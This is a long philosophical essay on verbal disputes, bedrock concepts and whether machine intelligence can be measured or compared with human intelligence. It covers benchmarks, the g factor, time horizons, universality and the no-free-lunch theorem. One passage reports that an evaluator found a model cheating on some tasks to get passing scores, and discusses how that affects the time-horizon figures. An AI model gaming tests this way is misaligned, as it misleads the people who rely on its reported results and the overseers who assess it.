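Chalmers argues that something similar happens in English with a few very basic concepts. Suppose two people discuss a lie that would make everyone happier. A follower of Kant thinks the lie would be wrong because it breaks a duty. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, thinks it would be right. If they ban "right" and "wrong", they can still disagree about whether someone ought to tell the lie. If they also ban "ought" and every other moral word, they can only describe the lie and its effects, and they agree about those. Yet their disagreement still seems to be about more than words.

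People who disagree about consciousness can likewise run out of other ways to state their disagreement. Someone who thinks that mice are conscious can say instead that mice have experiences, or that there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these are hardly more than synonyms. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock disputes, and the concepts that give rise to them bedrock concepts. He suggests that bedrock concepts may include consciousness, the moral "ought", existence, negation and perhaps the order of events in time. "Car" is not one, because two people who disagreed about whether a vehicle was a car, but agreed about everything else concerning it, could only be arguing about the word. The concept of an electron's spin is not one either, although spin may be a fundamental property in physics, because physicists can restate a dispute about it as a dispute about what role the property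 plays.

Anyone whose dispute looks verbal can claim to have reached bedrock. Chalmers says that this claim is rarely plausible, but he admits that he has no foolproof test for it. The method cannot provide one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that once we know how a creature tells things apart and reacts to them, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. Chalmers disagrees. Both would expect people to have nothing left to state after banning every word for experience, so they need other arguments, such as ones about whether we can conceive of a creature that behaves exactly like a mouse but has no experiences.

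Cohnitz objects that the idea of bedrock concepts makes it too easy for philosophers to count their disputes as substantive, because those disputes are usually about fundamental concepts. In an example he takes from Chalmers's earlier work, a human and a Martian look at two apples on a table. The human counts two objects, but the Martian counts three, because Martians also count the pair as an object. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But the human might insist that the pair does not *really* exist, and the Martian that it does. If each has a different basic concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's, new vocabulary will not help them. They are still only talking past each other, although on Cohnitz's reading Chalmers would have to call their dispute substantive.

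Cohnitz therefore separates shallow conceptual disagreements, which rational people can resolve by distinguishing two meanings, from deep ones, in which the parties have different concepts but cannot draw the distinction. Because deep disagreements are possible, a dispute that survives the method is not necessarily about the world. But they are hard to identify, and Cohnitz concedes that anyone who thinks disputes about logic or existence are of this kind needs independent evidence. People can also apply a shared concept very differently. Chalmers thinks that someone who says flies are conscious and someone who says only humans are could both be using the same basic concept of consciousness. He leaves open whether there is a single basic concept of existence. Restall's *Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants* (2015) suggests that merely verbal disputes about logical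 words such as "and" and "not" may in a certain sense be impossible.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

Vermeulen's main criticism is that banning a word may end a conversation without solving the problem that caused it. If two philosophers arguing about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants discover that they mean different things by "terrorism", they can stop arguing, but the next two philosophers to discuss terrorism will have the same trouble. Vermeulen imagines two possible versions of 2011 that each contain 20 cases of terrorism by one definition, but 22 and 20 by another. Until people choose a definition, they cannot say whether the two versions are alike with respect to terrorism. She calls such disputes "vital" and recommends resolving them by Carnap's method of explication.

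Chalmers can accept most of this, since he thinks people can have good reasons to prefer one meaning to another. It also seems sensible to ban the word before explicating it, because the two philosophers will find it easier to choose a definition of "terrorism" once they have described the attacks in other words and know which differences matter to each of them.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people often have this kind of argument without saying so. In their example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. Both taste it, and Oscar says it is spicy while Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and there may be no settled fact about how hot a dish has to be to count as spicy. But cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy, so Oscar and Callie have a reason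 to care about the word. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word differently to promote the use they each prefer. They treat an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete similarly, since both speakers knew how fast he was and which races he had won.

People can disagree in this way even if everything they literally say is true. Suppose someone says there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and someone else replies that there are two. On a common theory of number words, "there is one" literally means there is at least one, so both statements are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first believes there is exactly one. Similarly, Oscar's and Callie's statements can both be true by their own standards, but they cannot both get their way about how to use "spicy" in their kitchen.

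The speakers may not realise that they are negotiating how to use "spicy", and would perhaps say that they were talking about the chili. Banning the word would let them argue directly about whether to add more spice. The tomato importer could not avoid the word "vegetables", because the law used it.

Plunkett and Sundell use these examples against an old argument about moral language. In 1952, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who calls meek and gentle people "good" and meets cannibals who use the word for people who collect many scalps. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good", since they plainly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell, who reject the stereotype of cannibals, reply that the two sides might mean different things and be negotiating how to use the word. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient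 for a genuine dispute about values.

If Plunkett and Sundell are right, people can have a real moral dispute without sharing a basic concept of goodness. This weakens the case for treating "good" as a bedrock concept, but some bedrock concept may still be needed. If the missionary and the cannibals are negotiating how people *should* use "good", they apparently need to share a concept of what people should do. Plunkett and Sundell could avoid this requirement by describing the dispute as a conflict between plans, since the cannibals cannot both collect scalps and live as the missionary wants, whatever anyone means by "should".

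## Is intelligence a meaningful concept?

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, believes that large language models are intelligent. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, has said that current AI systems are not even as smart as a house cat. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) thinks such verdicts conflict because each person has a different aspect of intelligence in mind. Hinton is impressed by how the models behave, while LeCun notices how badly they plan and reason. Nguyen suggests that these debates would be clearer if each aspect had its own word, which is close to Chalmers's subscript gambit. But people also ask whether a machine could be *more* intelligent than a human, and it is not obvious that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of.

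### The case against

Nobody has produced a definition of intelligence that everyone accepts. Nguyen mentions a collection of about 70, from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and doubts that more effort would yield a universal one. Some definitions are clearly unsuitable for comparing people with machines. Elaine Rich, for example, defined artificial intelligence as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. Ng (2025) points out in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that this definition depends on what people are better at.

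Intelligence has no natural unit, and it seems to consist of many separate abilities. After a few weeks of training, pigeons can tell cancerous breast tissue from healthy tissue on microscope slides with high accuracy, but they cannot learn a language. To score a pigeon and a person on a single scale, we would have to decide how much reading slides counts compared with using language.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more basic objection when GPT-3, an early language model, was new. He called the concept of general intelligence meaningless, and found most accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means. The mystical accounts describe a power to solve any problem. Pinker defines intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.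 A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, so he concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments".

However, his definition lets us replace the claim that a machine is smarter than humans in every way with the claim that it would attain any goal people care about, in any environment they face, better than any human would. Perhaps no machine ever will, but this claim is not circular. The basketball example is also weaker than it looks. A coach who knows how to win probably knows how to lose without anyone noticing, and would do it better than someone who had never seen a game. The same knowledge serves both goals, so there may be far fewer abilities than goals.

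### A name for something unexplained

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years and chimpanzees none. Something about human brains lets us develop drugs, write novels and build particle accelerators, which mice and chimpanzees don't do. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "intelligence", and use the word to describe what a system can do rather than the processes inside it.

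On their view, a label can be useful long before anyone has defined it. People made fire without understanding combustion, and a forest fire can burn people whether or not they know any chemistry. A machine that did research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would change the world even if we decided it was not "truly intelligent".

*Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, an older post on LessWrong, compares the word "intelligence" to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. The writers typed "tech" wherever the plot needed a solution, and consultants filled in the jargon later. According to the post, nobody can use so vague a concept to estimate how great an advantage an AI would have. A commenter replied that vague statements can still mean something. "Your keys exist!" is useless to someone looking for her keys, but if she heard that they did not exist, she would conclude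 that something had destroyed them.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have identified a real difference between humans and chimpanzees, but it may have several causes. Humans have language, cooperate in large groups and inherit what earlier generations discovered. A person who grew up alone would not make major discoveries in chemistry. People used the word "jade" for centuries before chemists found that it covered two different minerals. If "intelligence" also covers several different things, the concept is still meaningful, but a machine could have some of them and lack others.

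### Could a machine be larger than a human?

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017), published on 1 April, parodies arguments against superhuman intelligence by offering seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and any future machine would surely be larger than humans on some metrics and smaller on others. The paper concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

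Cargo ships are larger than people by every reasonable measure of size, so it doesn't matter that nobody has agreed on a single one. The choice of measure matters only when it changes the answer, as when we ask whether a tall, thin man is larger than a short, fat one. So the lack of an agreed definition or unit of intelligence is not enough to rule out superhuman intelligence.

Several of the parody's other arguments fail just as clearly. One is that the belief in supersized machines must be false because evolution taught our ancestors to fear large rivals, but the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true. Another is that machines can never be *truly* large, in the sense of "living large". Someone who says a machine can never be truly intelligent may have a serious point about consciousness, but that point does not limit what the machine can do.

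The parody also observes that a human and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone. The same does not always hold for intelligence, since a person who kept overruling a modern chess program would make the team play worse than the program alone.

The argument from complexity is harder to dismiss. In the parody, nobody can build anything larger than a human because nobody fully understands how humans grow. Shipbuilders can ignore human growth because they know another way to make things big, by adding more steel. A sceptic could once reasonably say that nobody knew a comparable method for intelligence. But developers have since built very capable systems without understanding well how they work, as Nguyen emphasises, so building at least some mental abilities does not require a theory first.

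The parody does not answer the objection that abilities may not increase together as measures of size often do. A ship exceeds a person in height, weight and volume partly because geometry relates these quantities. Geometry does not guarantee that a system which is better at mathematics will also be better at persuasion or cooking. If abilities were completely separate, or if improving one usually made another worse, machines might always be like lamp posts, exceeding people in some respects but not others. Pinker's expectation of "better and better gadgets" would then be reasonable. We need evidence about whether abilities go together to know if it is.

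### Why human test scores go together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, *g*, was responsible. Psychologists commonly estimate it by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. It also predicts how people will do in education and at work, and different sets of tests yield versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95.

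These correlations do not show that *g* is a single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important ones and each test uses 500 at random. Any two tests will have about 250 abilities in common, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the best weighted sum accounts for

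(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55

or 55 per cent of the variance. This is within the range that psychologists find, although the model contains no general ability at all. Another theory is that abilities help each other to develop, as when a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. There is excellent evidence for the pattern but much less for the capacity. Pinker also accepts the pattern, and compares *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable even though it doesn't explain how cars move.

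The factor *g* also has little to do with the difference between humans and chimpanzees. It measures variation between people, so an ability that everyone has equally does not contribute to it, just as wheels do not explain why some cars are faster than others. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can speak, and speech may be a large part of what chimpanzees lack. Yudkowsky and Soares's label therefore refers to a different concept from the psychologists' *g*, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

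### Do machine test scores go together?

AI researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate even more strongly than human test scores do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

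But some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes. Krakauer tried to correct for this using 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the raw scores, and for 77 per cent after he subtracted a steady improvement over time. So the time trend explains part of the agreement, but apparently not most of it.

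The benchmarks may also be too similar to each other. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because they would expect AGI to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), as the *ADELE technical blog* points out.

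Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. In his data, its share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released since September 2024. But the first group has eight models and the second has four, too few to show a real change. He also finds that when he removes the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is not evidence of specialisation, because random noise treated the same way would produce an average of about −0.25. His general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average, which leaves scores that must add up to roughly zero. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively with each other after the removal, which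 is more interesting, although 19 models is a small sample for this too.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers a better clue about specialisation. One component accounts for about half the variance in Epoch's benchmark data, and a second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score highly on the second are good at computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five on it are all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on computer tasks.

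Epoch describes two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies many different tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as human test scores would under either Spearman's theory or Thomson's. Epoch treats the existence of "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be whether the models that lead on other benchmarks also lead on an unusual task that no developer had trained for.

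### One number from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If α is 1, a model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 per cent when its capability is one unit higher, and 88 per cent when it is two units higher. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. The original study used scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks, much as Wedgwood used silver to link his clay pyrometer to Fahrenheit's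 scale.

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can capture a model's capabilities, though they write that this is "of course not the case". They wanted to see whether the simplest method would be informative. The method predicts most scores fairly well, but it underestimates Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimates several of them on one that involves images.

The zero and the unit of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch currently sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one that scores 130. Epoch claims that, in theory, a rise of ten points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the size of each gap comes from the S-shaped curve that the method assumes for every benchmark.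 Other curves can fit the scores just as well, and would stretch some gaps and shrink others while leaving the order of the models much the same. The index is therefore better evidence of the models' order than of the size of the gaps between them.

### Measuring in minutes

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI ability in human working time, a unit that means something outside the tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a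 time horizon of about four minutes.

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for machines. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

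The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raises another problem. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, this one update's gain of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

Horizons also vary with the kind of task. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A model therefore has many time horizons, and METR's best-known chart shows only the one for its software tasks.

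METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In a separate note, METR estimates that correcting for errors in these times could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

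In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives three results, which depend on how METR counts those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours | Tasks the model completes honestly |
| Not at all | About 71 hours | Performance on the attempts without cheating |
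| As success | Over 270 hours | Tasks on which the model gets a passing score by any means |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes many of the model's failures if it cheats mainly when it cannot do a task honestly. Longer tasks would extend the range METR can measure but would not settle which of the three figures to use. Someone who wants to delegate work to the model needs the first figure, while the third is more relevant to someone worried about how the model might get round a safeguard.

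When Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October, the latest model on METR's chart was still Claude Mythos, added in May 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a newer estimate for OpenAI's model, but it measures something else, because Astra was tested without being allowed to write out its reasoning. The paper puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and one hour. This estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on these tasks as well.

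### Skill and the ability to learn

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model can do now. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that this is skill, not intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two people play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from ten thousand, the first is more intelligent in this sense, at least at chess.

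On this definition, a machine can be more skilled than a child but much less intelligent. Pinker points out that GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of speech, while children speak quite well after three years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a child is born with a brain shaped by evolution. Chollet's definition allows for such a head start, but it is hard to see how to measure it in words of text.

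Ng separates how well a system does something from how efficiently it learned to do it. He describes a language model that can no longer change but always answers a certain kind of problem correctly, and he calls it intelligent about those problems. On Chollet's definition, the model has skill without intelligence because it cannot learn anything new. By Carnap's standards, both concepts can be good. An employer who needs the same problems solved every day has reason to care about skill, while someone who wants to know how a system will cope with a new job should care more about how it learns. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed another measure, based on performance in all computable environments.

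### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Measures of machine intelligence resemble thermometers before Carnot and Kelvin. Those thermometers had arbitrary zeros and degrees, so they could not show that one thing was twice as hot as another, but they could show that boiling water is hotter than ice. They also gave readings outside the range in which they worked, as Gmelin's did in Siberia. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that AI researchers may be waiting for a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature.

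We have good reason to doubt that such a theory will come. Good thermometers of different kinds, such as Pouillet's, agreed closely where their ranges overlapped. Benchmarks agree much less, even for models with similar designs and training data, and they agree even less when we compare machines with people. Nguyen notes that AI systems can solve research-level problems in mathematics and still answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The essay imagines a bat scientist reporting that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

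People could also check thermometers against the direction of heat flow, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice. But to compare two minds, someone has to choose a contest, and that choice may affect which mind wins.

Finally, unlike water and thermometers, AI models and benchmarks are developed in response to each other. Developers train models to do well on popular tests, and researchers design new tests to tell the latest models apart. A rise in scores can therefore reflect a change in the models, in the tests or in how well the two fit each other.

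Early physicists had strong evidence that their thermometers measured a single property, and we have no comparable evidence that intelligence is one. But we can say that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, because we do better on almost any set of intellectual tasks anyone would choose. A machine that did better than people at all of these tasks would be more intelligent than we are, however we weighted them. If a machine is better at mathematics but worse at making coffee, we have to say which tasks we mean when we call it more intelligent.

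## Can anything be more general than human intelligence?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximately such systems.

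If LeCun is right, we can easily imagine something more general than a human, but if Hassabis is right, people may already be as general as anything can be, at least in theory.

### Are humans specialised?

LeCun's main example was chess. He said that people are terrible at it because we don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

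Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at whatever helped them survive, so walking seems easy to us and chess seems hard, although engineers found it much easier to make computers play chess than to make robots walk. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human player ever, but programs that are not especially difficult to write can beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that some animals have abilities people lack, such as echolocation.

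Carlsen's defeats show that machines can do better than people, but not that people can do only a few things. An athlete who came second in every Olympic event would be the most versatile in history without winning any of them. Echolocation is a better example of a limit on the range of things people can do. Yet some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, with much less precision than bats.

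Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we cannot notice what we are unable to think about. The fraction is certainly tiny. A grid of ten by ten squares, each black or white, can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, and the number of ways to sort those pictures into two groups is 2 raised to that power. People, mice and supercomputers are all about equally narrow by this standard, because none of them could learn more than a minute proportion of these groupings. Almost all of the groupings are random, so nobody would want to learn them.

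Much of the dispute disappears if we avoid the word "general". Both sides agree that Carlsen is not a perfect player and that finite systems have to specialise. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, and LeCun about what it can do with the time and memory it has. They may still disagree about whether a brain with unlimited resources really could learn anything computable, a claim that Goldfeder and colleagues consider far from obvious.

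Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. A system would have this if it could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. Such a system would have a wider range of abilities than any person. So although they deny that anyone has general intelligence, they clearly think that something could be more general, in the ordinary sense, than a human.

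### Computational universality

The theoretical limit that Hassabis mentioned comes from Alan Turing. In 1936, Turing described simple machines that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one of them, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if someone writes that machine's table on its tape. Modern computers are universal in nearly the same sense. With the right program and enough memory and time, a computer can carry out any algorithm, as Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* explains.

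The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that anyone could compute by following rules. This is not a theorem, because "following rules" is an informal notion, but every precise definition people have proposed is equivalent to Turing's or weaker.

The physicist David Deutsch applies universality to minds. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he argues that the laws of physics allow a computer to emulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as we like. He concludes that artificial general intelligence must be possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he also argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people can use computers to make up the difference, so he thinks no machine could surpass us in kind. According to the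 Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said in a talk that artificial general intelligences would be people, presumably for this reason.

Universal computers can differ in what they achieve in a given time. Imagine two that run the same programs and have as much memory as they need. One performs a billion steps per second and the other performs one. Given unlimited time, they can compute the same things, but a calculation that takes the fast computer an hour would take the slow one about 114,000 years. In a day, the slow computer can finish only calculations of up to 86,400 steps. The fast one can finish all of those and many longer ones, so it has the wider range under any realistic deadline.

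The same is true of people. Chess is a finite game, so a patient person with enough paper could in theory play it perfectly by working backwards from every possible ending. But there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and at one per second she would need more than 10³⁶ years, so being able to play perfectly in theory would not help her win a real game.

Deutsch could accept all this, since his claim is about differences in kind. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that enough differences in quantity amount to a difference in kind. A true universal machine has infinite memory and can run any program, while a person has a finite brain that nobody can wipe and reload, so there may be theories that no human brain can hold. Another commenter, alanf, replies that if people learn to write artificial general intelligences, people will be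 able to simulate those systems, so memory and speed will not limit what people can understand.

This reply confuses running a mind with understanding what it understands. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules. The man has not learned Chinese, even if the whole system understands it. Likewise, someone who simulated a superior mind with pencil and paper might learn nothing about its theories. So even if people can compute anything a Turing machine can, they may not be able to understand everything.

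It is also hard to find evidence for Deutsch's claim. Every explanation that people know of is one that somebody has understood, but this would be true even if there were others we could not understand. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there is something humans cannot think of, no human can think of it.

Universality therefore involves several claims of different kinds. Turing proved that universal machines exist. Whether any physical device could compute more than they can depends on the laws of nature, which probably rule it out, just as they rule out travelling faster than light. The question has a clear meaning because we can say what such a device would do. For example, it might determine whether any given program would ever stop, which no Turing machine can do. The claim that people are universal explainers is about humans, and is much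 less certain. A machine would be evidence against it if the machine's theories kept making correct predictions that ours could not, and no amount of teaching enabled anyone to understand them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the "no free lunch" theorem rules out truly general intelligence. David Wolpert proved a well-known version in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem concerns a learner that sees the correct labels for some cases and has to predict the rest. If there are two possible labels, every learner gets 50 per cent of the unseen cases right on average over all possible problems.

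The smallest example has two points, today and tomorrow, and two values, 0 for dry and 1 for wet. Only four functions assign a value to each point. A forecaster sees today's weather and predicts tomorrow's by one of three rules:

| Today | Tomorrow | "Same as today" | "Opposite of today" | "Always dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
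| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

Each rule is right for two of the four functions, and no other rule could do better. Whatever the forecaster sees today fits two functions that have different values for tomorrow, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

The result depends on counting the four functions equally. Suppose the weather usually stays the same, so the first and last functions each occur 40 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent each. "Same as today" is then right 80 per cent of the time, "opposite of today" 20 per cent, and "always dry" 50 per cent. Counting all functions equally amounts to assuming that what we have seen is no evidence about what we have not seen, in which case nobody could learn, however clever they were.

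Goldblum and colleagues describe the difference between that world and ours in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but most sequences have no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. At most one in 512 sequences of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence. If all sequences were equally likely, we would hardly ever see data that could be compressed much. But when the group used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most sets of labels became far shorter.

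Real problems from different fields also seem to have some structure in common. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned to make predictions that generalised to new cases, although the pictures looked nothing like photographs. Goldblum and colleagues also note that a few kinds of neural network that can handle both text and images have replaced separate methods for each.

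Averaged over all functions, every learner, whether a physicist or a machine, does no better than a tossed coin, so the theorem does not show that people are more specialised than anything else. An average score above 50 per cent would be a contradiction. A learner that does better than people on some functions must do worse on others. No learner can therefore beat people at every conceivable prediction task, but a machine could still beat them at every task that arises in our world.

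Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This is a problem only if every task needs its own share, and someone who learns arithmetic can use it in a shop, a kitchen and a laboratory. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can do harm when they conflict. They also point to AlphaFold, a program that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by specialising in that task. It would be surprising if a robot that folds laundry could predict them equally well. But a general system does not have to match AlphaFold unaided, because it can use AlphaFold, as biologists do.

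### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

An average over every possible problem is more informative if some problems count for more than others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, weight them by simplicity. They begin with an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent can only choose "up" or "down", and it earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

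Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum includes every computable environment μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scored 1 in the most complex environment and 0.1 in the other two would have a universal intelligence of about 0.017. A generalist that scored 0.6 and 0.5 in the two simpler environments and 0.1 in the most complex would have about 0.091. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that only records which actions have led to rewards.

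The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum has to be finite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Real datasets can be compressed, which is some evidence that simple patterns are common in our world, but it is not evidence for weights that halve with every bit in particular.

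The agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure is called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter's measure uses the same weights, so no agent can be more intelligent than AIXI by this measure.

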